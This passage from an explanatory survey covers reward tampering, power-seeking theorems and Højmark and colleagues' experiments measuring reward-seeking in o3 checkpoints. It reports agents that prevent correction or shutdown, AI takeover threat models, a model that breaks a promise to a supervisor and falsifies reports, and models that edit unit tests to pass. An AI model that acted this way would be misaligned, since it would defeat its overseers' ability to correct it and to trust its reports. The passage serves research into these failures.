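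Another defence would be to have other AIs guard the powerful one. Cohen answers that guards who also maximise long-term reward would have no reason to refuse if it offered to secure maximum reward for all of them. This answer depends on the guards satisfying the same assumptions as the AI they guard. An offer of permanent reward would not motivate a guard that imitates careful people or cares only about the next few minutes. Setting two agents against each other, so that one gains whatever the other loses, also seems unstable to Cohen, since either might gain a lasting advantage.

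In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival because it would compete with people for resources. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* quotes Cohen as saying that the agent "can always use more energy" to strengthen the defences around its sensors, even against the remote possibility of a comet. That would leave no energy for people to grow food.

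The word "always" may be too strong. If the agent's chance of losing the signal is already down to one in ten million, a further project is worthwhile only if it removes more risk than it adds. Cohen accepts that an agent in this position would become warier of doing new things, but by then it might already have taken most of what people need.

### Evaluating plans by the present reward function

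Isolating the reward process may work only until the agent is capable enough to get round the defences. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) therefore look for ways to design agents that would gain nothing by tampering, however capable they became.

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to check whether an agent could increase its reward by seizing the reward signal. In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for a reward it maximises, and a circle for anything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow leads into a decision from information the agent has when it decides. An instrumental goal is an event the agent would bring about in order to increase its reward. An event can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a path of arrows from a decision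 to a reward.

The register example has two such paths, one from the agent's action through finished work to reward and the other from the action through the register to reward. The second path means that tampering may be an instrumental goal, though not that it must be, because an arrow shows only a possible effect. If a designer removes every path through the register, the agent has no reason to change the register for the sake of reward.

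One way to do this, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, and $\Theta_t$ the reward function installed at that time. A standard agent at time $k$ maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

so it can gain by changing the later functions. The alternative is to maximise

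$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k),$$

in which the present function scores the whole future. Suppose the present function counts finished tasks, and a rewrite would replace it with one that always gives 1. Over 20 steps, working scores 16. Rewriting first and then working scores only 15.2, and if the new function leads the agent to idle, rewriting scores 0. The prospect of a higher number in the register has no effect on the choice.

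This agent may still resist correction. Suppose its reward function wrongly rewards every form it files, and the developers are about to install a better function. With 20 steps left, the agent expects to file 0.8 forms a step if nothing changes and 0.5 after the correction, and it can spend one step preventing the correction. If it takes this change in its own behaviour into account, it expects to file 15.2 forms by preventing the correction and 10 by allowing it, so it prevents the correction.

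Everitt and colleagues describe a second version that plans as if it will always follow its present function. It values preventing the change at 15.2 and carrying on at 16, so it lets the developers proceed. Once they install the new function, it follows that one.

The paper illustrates the difference with a small grid world in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the function they first installed rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles. An optimal standard agent makes the function reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. The agent that accounts for its future behaviour avoids the user and gathers rocks. The agent that ignores its future behaviour walks past the user and gathers diamonds, as the designers wanted.

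These results require that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, an agent might change its function to convince others that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world, not its own later versions. For the agent that accounts for its future behaviour, the function must carry no information about how the world will change. Otherwise, the agent might change it to learn from the user's reaction.

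Another approach is to treat the intended reward as a fixed fact that the agent can't alter, and the user's feedback as evidence about it. The agent then gains nothing by corrupting the feedback, provided it can recognise corrupted evidence. It still gains from better evidence, so it might forcibly interrogate the user. It might also dismiss a genuine correction if its designers misdescribed how people give feedback.

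### Fooling a function that nobody has changed

Judging plans by the present function protects the function but not the information it reads. If it reads a log that the agent can write to, false entries count as finished tasks, as they did for AIXI with a utility function. When one step of forgery makes every later step appear successful, forgery scores 19 in a 20-step run and work scores 16. The present function gives both scores, so freezing it doesn't help. Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the function's input. One of their examples is a self-driving car that stops driving after it finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived.

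In theory, a reward function that takes the agent's whole history of actions and observations as input can avoid this. If a fixed way of acting reliably does the task, the function can give reward only while the agent acts that way. But designers who knew that way of acting could simply program the agent to follow it.

Bill Hibbard's proposal is more practical. The function scores what the agent believes about the world rather than what its sensors currently show. An agent that has forged the log knows that the tasks are unfinished, so a function that read its beliefs correctly would give it nothing. This also solves the delusion box problem, since the agent knows that it programmed the box.

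Everitt and colleagues add that the agent might then change how it forms beliefs, so it should judge its plans using its current method. The function must also be able to interpret those beliefs, and the agent's observations must at least sometimes reveal whether the task has been done. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that the agent also needs an accurate model of the world, although an agent without one has simpler problems. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair.

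Combining these designs can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering under the stated assumptions. The designs don't help if the function rewards the wrong thing, as with the chess program that earns points for captures. They also require a reward function that the agent can use to evaluate imagined futures. In Cohen and colleagues' argument, the agent has only past rewards and has to guess what they were for. Developers could train a model to predict a person's approval and let the agent consult it, but the agent would then look for outcomes that the model overrates.

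### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent is a version of AIXI that is cautious because it considers a large negative reward, $-L$, possible. Before each step, the agent estimates the value of its best plan on a scale where a reward of 1 forever is worth 1 and a reward of $-L$ forever is worth $-L$. If the estimate is $-1$ or lower, a trusted mentor, who can be a person or another AI, takes the step instead. Mentors also take over for longer stretches at random times so that the agent can learn from them.

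The safety proof depends on the same kind of altered program that defeated the KL penalty, except that the added instruction is now "once event $E$ happens, pay $-L$ forever". If such programs hold a share $w$ of the total weight when $E$ happens, the agent's best plan is worth at most

$$1-(L+1)\,w,$$

which is $-1$ or lower once $L+1$ reaches $2/w$. For an event that takes 20 bits to describe, $w$ is about one in a million (ignoring a fixed constant), so an $L$ of about 2.1 million is enough. The agent also applies this reasoning to the action it is considering, so it won't take an action that would itself be the first occurrence of $E$.

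For a large enough $L$, the maximising part of the agent is therefore guaranteed never to cause $E$ before a mentor has. This holds for any event that a short enough program can recognise from the record of actions and percepts. If no mentor ever writes to the register, the agent won't either. Holding a card in front of the camera for the first time is also unprecedented, so this agent expects to lose a lot of reward by running a test that Cohen assumed would lose it little.

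The protection weakens as an event becomes familiar. If $L$ is a thousand times the size that the theorem requires for the first rewrite, the maximising part can't cause any of the first 36 rewrites. Once mentors have carried out 36 rewrites, perhaps for repairs, the theorem no longer rules out a rewrite by the agent.

A second theorem shows that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. The number of exceptions in the first $T$ steps grows at most slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. Mentors act less and less often, but the decline is slow under the theorem's schedule. At step $t$ the chance of handing over to a mentor is $t^{-1/3}$, and the mentor then acts for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, mentors would still be taking about 70% of steps around step one million, 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion.

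The agent also defers whenever its estimate is too low. The expected number of steps on which this happens has a finite upper bound, which rises in proportion to $L$. With $L$ at 2.1 million, $\gamma$ at 0.99 and an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 145 billion steps. The true number may be far smaller, but each extra bit in the description of a possible catastrophe doubles both the $L$ that the agent needs and this bound.

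Both theorems assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. The performance theorem also requires that true rewards are never negative, and the safety guarantee is useful only if the mentors never cause the catastrophe themselves. Like AIXI, the agent is incomputable, and nobody has tested an approximation of it. It can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may refuse to produce a cure that no mentor could have found.

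Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the design could also fail if the agent built a successor without the handcuffs, because a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor. The guarantee would prevent this only if a short enough program could recognise the act of building such a successor.

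## Instrumental goals and which systems would pursue them

The agent that stopped its overseer from repairing the register pursued control as an instrumental goal, only to get reward. Many researchers expect capable agents to seek control whatever their ultimate goals are. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces the idea to Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. They and others have proposed that agents with very different goals would try to survive, keep their goals from being altered, and acquire resources, information and better ways of thinking. Most of these are forms of power, since they leave an agent better able to get what it wants.

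### Three claims about power

Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this combines two claims, and that the argument for catastrophe needs a third:

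1. Power would help with many different goals.
2. Many agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually want several things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The third claim is even stronger than the second. Most people work for money, but very few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

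The remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee once it is dead supports only the first claim. The usual informal argument for the third is that developers will deploy misaligned AIs, meaning AIs with goals people don't want them to have, and that such AIs would try to take over. Thorstad replies that an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned in this sense but harmless. The argument needs an AI that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or that values something else enough to outweigh it. He thinks the known cases of faulty rewards and misgeneralised goals fall well short of this, partly because many involve very simple agents that lack a language model's understanding of instructions and morality.

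### Counting reward functions

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). In a small example of how it works, an agent can either turn itself off permanently or walk into a corridor that leads to a workshop and a library, and it can stay in either room for good. It maximises its average reward over an endless run, so only where it ends up matters. The example assigns rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three end points in every possible order.

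| Off | Workshop | Library | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Turn off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Turn off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six. With $k$ rooms instead of two, it is best in $k/(k+1)$ of cases, which is 90% for nine rooms.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes turning off the best choice, exchanging the rewards of Off and the workshop makes staying on the best choice. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so staying on is best under at least as many reward functions as turning off is. The theorem extends this to any two sets of end points where one contains a relabelled copy of the other.

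Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions $R$, of what an optimal agent could achieve from there:

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\bigr].$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the highest expected return from state $s$. The formula subtracts the reward for being in $s$, which the agent can't influence, and the fraction in front converts the total to an amount per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2. For an agent with a very long horizon, the corridor has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

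The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe fully, and it gives every reordering of the rewards the same weight. The tendency to stay on also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that counts only its next reward would compare the reward for Off with the reward for the corridor. Off has the higher reward in half of the reorderings, so the agent would turn itself off in those.

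The action that leads to more power is also not always the best one. In one of their environments, the first of two actions leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the second to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. For the rest, going through the more powerful state would be a detour.

The theorem applies to any policy with the highest possible return, including one that acts from a lookup table and predicts nothing. It therefore covers systems that aren't reward maximisers in the strict sense, provided they perform as well as an ideal one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that designers try to choose good reward functions. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents with long horizons would gather resources at the expense of other agents.

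### What the count leaves out

Thorstad first objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking over. If an AI were trying to disempower people, the theorem would help explain why they couldn't switch it off, but it doesn't show that an AI would try. Power in the theorem means the ability to achieve goals, which would be just as useful to an agent that wanted to save the whales. Keeping options open might even be a reason to leave people alone. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

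This objection is strong, and the original paper's only answer to it is the conjecture about resources. The argument that a reward maximiser would seize its reward signal avoids the objection because it starts from a particular goal and doesn't depend on what most goals would favour.

The count also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has three states and the only alternatives are the workshop and the library, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in three-fifths of the reorderings. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now go there and stay. Either adding such states is an easy solution to the problem, or a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and treat them as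 one. But if the number of states matters so little, the fact that there is only one off state is little evidence about shutdown either.

One possible reply is to let the agent postpone its decision. Suppose the corridor also has a door to Dreamland. An agent that stays on can then do everything an agent in Dreamland can do, after a short delay that doesn't affect its average reward. Staying on is therefore at least as good for every reward function, however many states Dreamland has. This argument doesn't depend on counting states, but its result is weaker, because an agent that likes Dreamland best has no reason to wait.

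Thorstad's remaining objection, which seems the most serious, is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reorderings of them. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street and would never rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, three-quarters of the reorderings of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. The other orderings matter only if the process that gave an agent its values could easily have produced them instead.

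### From optimal policies to trained ones

Two later papers are attempts to bring the training process into the argument. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace the optimal policy with any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each outcome. Suppose that, whenever a setting makes the procedure turn the agent off, $n$ different reorderings of that setting would make it keep the agent on, and that no two of these reorderings ever give the same setting. The procedure is then "retargetable", and at least $n$ times as many settings favour keeping the agent on as favour turning it off.

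Maximising reward is a retargetable procedure, and so is choosing an end point at random, which keeps the agent on two times out of three in the example. Another is a rule with a dial numbered 1 to 6 that turns the agent off only at 1. A rule that turns the agent off at every setting is not retargetable. The result therefore also holds for procedures that don't maximise reward. "Tending to seek power" can be a very weak property, since a random choice has it too.

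In the more interesting case, the procedure is a whole training process, and its setting is the reward function the developers choose. The training process is then retargetable, and the policy it produces may seek power. Whether real training is retargetable depends partly on exploration. If developers moved all the reward from working to rewriting the register, a policy that almost never tried the rewrite would probably learn nothing from the change. Turner and Tadepalli expect more powerful training methods to be easier to retarget, and so to produce stronger tendencies to seek power.

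Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply this theorem to the goals an agent might learn. They assume that the agent learns a goal under which its behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, for example, both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level would qualify. Rewards for states the agent never visited can be anything, because they make no difference to its behaviour in training. Suppose the agent then faces a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, and carrying on gives access to $n$ states that it can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit its training lead it to avoid shutdown.

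This partly addresses Thorstad's objection, because it counts only goals that are compatible with training. But it still assumes that training picks one of those goals at random, that the new situation leads to no state the agent saw in training, and that the shutdown state is also new. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent whose developers often switched it off during training and rewarded it for cooperating. A trained network also usually behaves in unfamiliar situations much as it did in similar ones, so its preferences there are unlikely to be random. Krakovna and Kramar call their main assumptions simplifications and would like later work to relax them. Their result does require a maximiser, but one that maximises the goal it has learned, which may not be the reward it was trained on.

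### An agent with random goals

Tarsney asks what can be predicted about an agent if nothing is known about its goals. His "random agent" maximises expected utility over final outcomes. The utilities come from a probability distribution that doesn't favour any outcome in advance, doesn't rule out any range of possible values, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. When a random agent chooses between having more or less of something, that thing is

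- weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose more of it as less;
- strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose more;
- absolutely convergent if the agent chooses more with probability 1.

Each must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. Tarsney then defines an agent's power by its available lotteries, the sets of probabilities for the outcomes it could bring about. One position can offer more than another in several ways.

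| What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and some extra ones | Strict |
| Extra lotteries in every direction around those the other offers | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and some extra ones | Weak only |
| Extra lotteries in every direction around a relabelled copy | Strict |

Survival normally fits the first row, because by doing nothing a living agent can usually get whatever would follow from its death. The same reasoning applies to the door from the corridor to Dreamland. Money, energy and computing power are closer to the second row, since they can help with almost any aim.

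Suppose there are three possible outcomes. A poor agent can give its preferred outcome a 60% chance, with 20% for each of the others. A rich agent can raise that to 90%, with 5% for each of the others. Any agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes would rather be rich, and would take some risk to become rich. If it values only one outcome, it will accept up to a 33% chance that the attempt leaves it with a worthless outcome. If it values two outcomes equally and wants only to avoid the third, it will accept up to a 16% chance.

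In many choices, though, each position offers something the other doesn't. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise any one of them to 25%, with about 8% for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that only wants one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 25% instead of 11%. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will tend to choose.

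Real choices nearly always open some possibilities and close others, so he concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may have limited use for prediction. He expects it to be more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can satisfy almost any utility function. If future AIs live among many competing powers, as people do now, seeking power will usually be risky and will require them to give up other things, such as a quiet life. The thesis would then be little help in predicting what they do.

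For random agents, Tarsney gives good support to the first of Thorstad's claims and qualified support to the second. The third becomes more plausible if takeover is feasible, but it still depends on whether an agent's gain is everyone else's loss. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza would each accept anyone else's choice of toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's gain in power is at least partly a loss for the others. Tarsney also doesn't claim that real AIs will have anything like random goals.

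Tarsney's results assume that an agent maximises expected utility, but not that it maximises reward. An agent that disliked seeking power for its own sake might refuse to seek it even when power would serve its other aims. He suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking for power, so the weak and strict results might still hold. Developers would hope to know more than that about a system they had trained.

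### Whether AIXI seeks power for its own sake

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* makes the stronger claim that AIXI-like agents would seek power even when it brings no extra reward. Empowerment here means the most information an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. In a predictable world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so eight reachable states give 3 bits and two give 1 bit.

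The argument concerns Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions with a mixture of policies $\zeta$. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy, the central equation is roughly

$$\text{variational empowerment}=\text{empowerment}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\zeta).$$

The last term measures how much Self-AIXI's predictions differ from the best policy. As the agent learns, this term falls to zero and variational empowerment rises until it equals true empowerment. The paper takes this to mean that the agent maximises empowerment and seeks power as a direct result.

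That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because the equation describes a gap that closes wherever the agent is. Suppose the most rewarding room has only two reachable states, while a less rewarding room has eight. Learning might raise variational empowerment in the first room from 0.4 bits to 1 bit, but the agent has no reason to move to the second.

AIXI's formula maximises only reward, so AIXI would be indifferent between two rooms that always led to the same reward. The paper acknowledges that an agent interested only in external reward might be indifferent in such a case. A designer could add a bonus for empowerment, and the resulting agent would want power for its own sake, but it would no longer be AIXI, which values power only as a means to reward.

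### Imitators

An ideal imitator has no goal that power would help it achieve. If 5% of the workers in its records resisted when someone came to switch them off, it resists 5% of the time in the same situation, however many reward functions favour resistance. If all the workers accepted shutdown, the imitator resembles the rule that turns the agent off at every setting, because changing the reward function does not change what it does.

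One can still apply Turner and Tadepalli's theorem by treating the training data as the setting. If we swap "off" and "workshop" throughout the records, the imitator's behaviour swaps too, so most rearrangements of the records would produce an imitator that stays on. But developers train on the actual records, mostly written by people, not a random rearrangement. The theorem is therefore almost no help in predicting what the imitator will do, and looking at the records is much better.

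Those records contain many instrumental goals, because people save money, avoid danger and seek promotion. An imitator will do these things, or write characters who do them, about as often as people do in similar circumstances. It will also copy the limits that Thorstad describes, so its characters will apply for jobs far more often than they rob banks. The records also include tyrants and fictional machines that take over the world, and a prompt can make the imitator likely to produce such a character.

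Asking an imitator for a high score can lead it to resist shutdown, just as it could lead it to rewrite the register. Suppose an overseer switches each worker off after 10 steps of a 20-step run, unless the worker spends one step preventing it. As before, each step of work earns 1 point with probability 0.8. A worker who accepts shutdown can score at most 10 points, while one who prevents it works for 19 steps and averages 15.2. If 1% of the workers in the records prevented shutdown, an imitator responds to prompts for different scores as follows.

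| Score in the prompt | Chance that the imitator prevents shutdown |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| At least 10 | 8.6% |
| At least 11 | 100% |

Only workers who prevented shutdown scored 11 points or more. Thorstad's first claim is enough to make an imitator resist shutdown in this way. If power helps people succeed, then successful people in the records will have had more power than average, and asking the imitator for success makes it more likely to copy whatever they did to get that power. How far the imitator goes still depends on how far someone in the records went, or on what it infers such a person would do.

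### Means that the reward treats as ends

An agent can also pursue an instrumental goal without working out that it would be useful, if its reward function rewards the means directly. Marklund and colleagues show that this can turn out very badly even when the error in the reward function is small. Their model has three states. In the first, the agent gets a reward of 0 at each step and has a small chance of moving to the second. The second gives a reward of -1 and leads to the third, which gives a large reward and returns the agent to the first.

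Suppose the chance of getting out is 1 in 50 and the large reward is 20. A full round takes 52 steps on average and brings 19, or 0.37 per step. Now suppose the reward function mistakenly gives 1 for the second state instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress. Full rounds then appear to bring 0.40 per step, but staying in the second state appears to bring 1 per step, so the policy that maximises this faulty reward stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get. In this example, any mistaken reward above 0.39 for the second state has the same effect.

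Errors like this arise easily when developers learn a reward function from people's choices. Someone comparing two clips of an agent may prefer the one that ends closer to success because they expect success to follow. The standard method assumes that they judge only what happens in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge in this forward-looking way and make unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward for each state equals the future reward people expect from it, apart from a constant. The method therefore rewards every useful stage on the way to a goal as if it were valuable in itself.

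This happened in a trained policy in an earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting reward for being close to progress. The failure can therefore occur whenever training is effective enough to find the higher-scoring behaviour, even if the agent doesn't calculate expected reward when it acts.

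Something similar could happen with shutdown. Suppose people want an agent to finish its work and switch itself off, and the learned reward function gives it a small reward for each step towards this. The agent may then put off the last step indefinitely to keep collecting reward. Marklund and colleagues describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself, though strictly the agent stays on to get reward. A clearer case of treating something useful as an end in itself would be an assistant that earns approval for obtaining money or access to computers because these usually help with a task. Training could teach it to obtain them even when they help nobody.

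Their proof of severe failure covers only the three-state model, and they think their formal definition of the error is probably too strict for real reward functions. They expect the problem to arise when the real goal can rarely be reached but a step towards it is easy to repeat and has little value in itself. A base model has no learned reward function, so it can't acquire an instrumental goal in this way until developers use one to fine-tune it or filter its outputs.

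## Experiments on reward-seeking in language models

A model that serves its user and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a case where the user and the grader want different things and the model knows what each wants.

Reading a model's reasoning sometimes reveals reward-seeking. In one test, a user asked a version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for a random odd number, while a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But models can act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and their reasoning often has no clear connection with what they do next. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore measure behaviour instead.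 In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they change what a model believes about its grader and check how far its behaviour follows the new belief.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers train two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards some feature $f$ of the output, while another authority $D$ prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. Both copies then do the same tasks, with prompts that mention neither preference. If $R$ is how often the feature appears, the gap is

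$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $G$ is the grader. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

In the register example, suppose one copy learns that the grader rewards work and the operator wants the register rewritten, while the other learns that the grader rewards rewriting the register and the operator wants work.

| What the model follows | Works if the grader rewards work | Works if the grader rewards rewriting | Gap |
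|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| The operator | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| A habit of working | 97% | 97% | 0 |

A model that followed the grader half the time and the operator the other half would also have a gap of 0, so the gap shows the balance between the two influences but not how strong either one is.

Højmark and colleagues used documents about two authorities with conflicting preferences, because documents about only one gave misleading results. For example, they trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a European law that favoured a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that cared only about its users might copy the grader's taste because it assumed that users shared it.

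The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might not believe an odd statement in a prompt, or might recognise the conflict as a test and do what it thought the testers wanted. The documents describe only what each authority prefers, not how a model behaves, so the model has no example to imitate.

Most of the experiments used three matters of coding style with no right answer:

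- building a list in one compact expression or with a loop;
- single or double quotation marks;
- catching errors or letting the program fail at once.

The experiments set the grader against one of three other authorities: the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The law served as a control, since it has little relevance to coding. Each copy of the model was trained on about 9,200 documents, half for the grader and half for the other authority.

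### Models with a known aim

The researchers checked the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version favoured whoever it had been trained to please. When the choice was between compact expressions and loops, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

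On three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, not to the method. When they asked that version directly, it named users as its target on 82% of questions, while the other two versions named theirs on 99% and 94%. The original model had also favoured the grader, and the extra training did move it towards users.

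That is a reasonable explanation, but it makes a positive gap weak evidence of what a model mainly serves. Some documents may also be more convincing than others. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence, because both versions are measured with the same documents.

### The trend during o3's training

The main experiment compared four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning run in which OpenAI trained o3 for capabilities. None had been through safety training. The researchers trained 36 models from each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions.

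Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in favour of the grader over users, leadership and EU law all grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to authorities in general.

The increase was clearer on some tasks than others. On the short Python problems, the probability that the late gap exceeded the early one was over 99% for every pairing with the grader. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, it was 17% for the grader against users. These probabilities account for the limited number of answers, but not for variation between training runs. In a separate check on a smaller model, five repeats of one setting gave rates within six points of each other, though their training documents largely overlapped.

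### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty, because quotation marks are harmless. In one coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish without it. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each group broke its promise.

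| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing increased the model's odds of breaking a promise about twofold at the early checkpoint and 68-fold at the late one.

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing therefore didn't make the model more dishonest, but learning that the grader rewards honesty made it honest. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that a grader running unit tests would fail an honest answer, so it made the promise and broke it.

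The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying regulatory reports. This is good evidence of reward-seeking, and more worrying than a change in coding style. A developer who tested the late checkpoint while it believed the grader rewarded honesty would have found it honest nine times out of ten.

### Models that had learned to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Redwood rewarded the models for passing unit tests without checking how they passed, and both learned to edit the test files. When the models chose between compact expressions and loops in short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, another model with published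 weights, it rose from 2 to 15.

The documents never mentioned the trick the models had learned. Learning only to edit test files would not explain a change in coding style, so the training seems to have produced something more general. Before seeing these measurements, Redwood had noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly.

### Other explanations for the gap

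A gap could arise because a model remembers the grader's preferences but not its users', in which case it isn't choosing the grader over the users. On four of the task sets, the researchers counted how often the o3 checkpoints mentioned each authority's preferences in their reasoning. The models wrote almost exclusively about the grader, and generally mentioned it more often later in training.

Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each rival of the grader. But few answers from the early checkpoint passed this filter, at most 1.1% on ten of the 14 task sets. An answer could also pass if its reasoning recalled only the grader's preference, so the filter doesn't rule out that the model remembered that preference but not the rival's. The transcript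 about the broken promise shows that the late checkpoint sometimes recalled both preferences and chose the grader anyway, but it doesn't show how often this happened.

They found little support for several other explanations. The gap grew even among answers with reasoning of similar length. When they asked the checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents seemed, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for all the authorities, so it didn't appear to trust the documents about the grader more than the rest. They haven't tested whether a model that is better at programming simply associates code with graders more than with users. They suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide.

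A cheaper version of the experiment, which put the conflicting preferences in the prompt, had a different result. Both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader's preferences, but the gap didn't consistently grow between the early checkpoint and the later one, and at some positions in the prompt it was larger for the early checkpoint. With gpt-5.5, a later OpenAI model, adding one line that suggested a hidden purpose changed gaps of 19 and 40 points to −9 and −5.

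Højmark and colleagues think this version fails because capable models see through it. They report that the late checkpoint reasoned more about the test itself and was generally worse at following instructions. This explanation is plausible, but they argue against the prompts partly because the results don't show the increase they expected. The claim that reward-seeking grew during o3's training therefore depends heavily on the document-based method.

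In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) give a reason for caution about that method too. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as helping developers find weaknesses. The model then held this belief by every measure they tried. It defended the belief in debate and approved of its own cheating. They expected the belief to make later training on cheating less harmful, but the model ended up more misaligned than one that had never read the documents.

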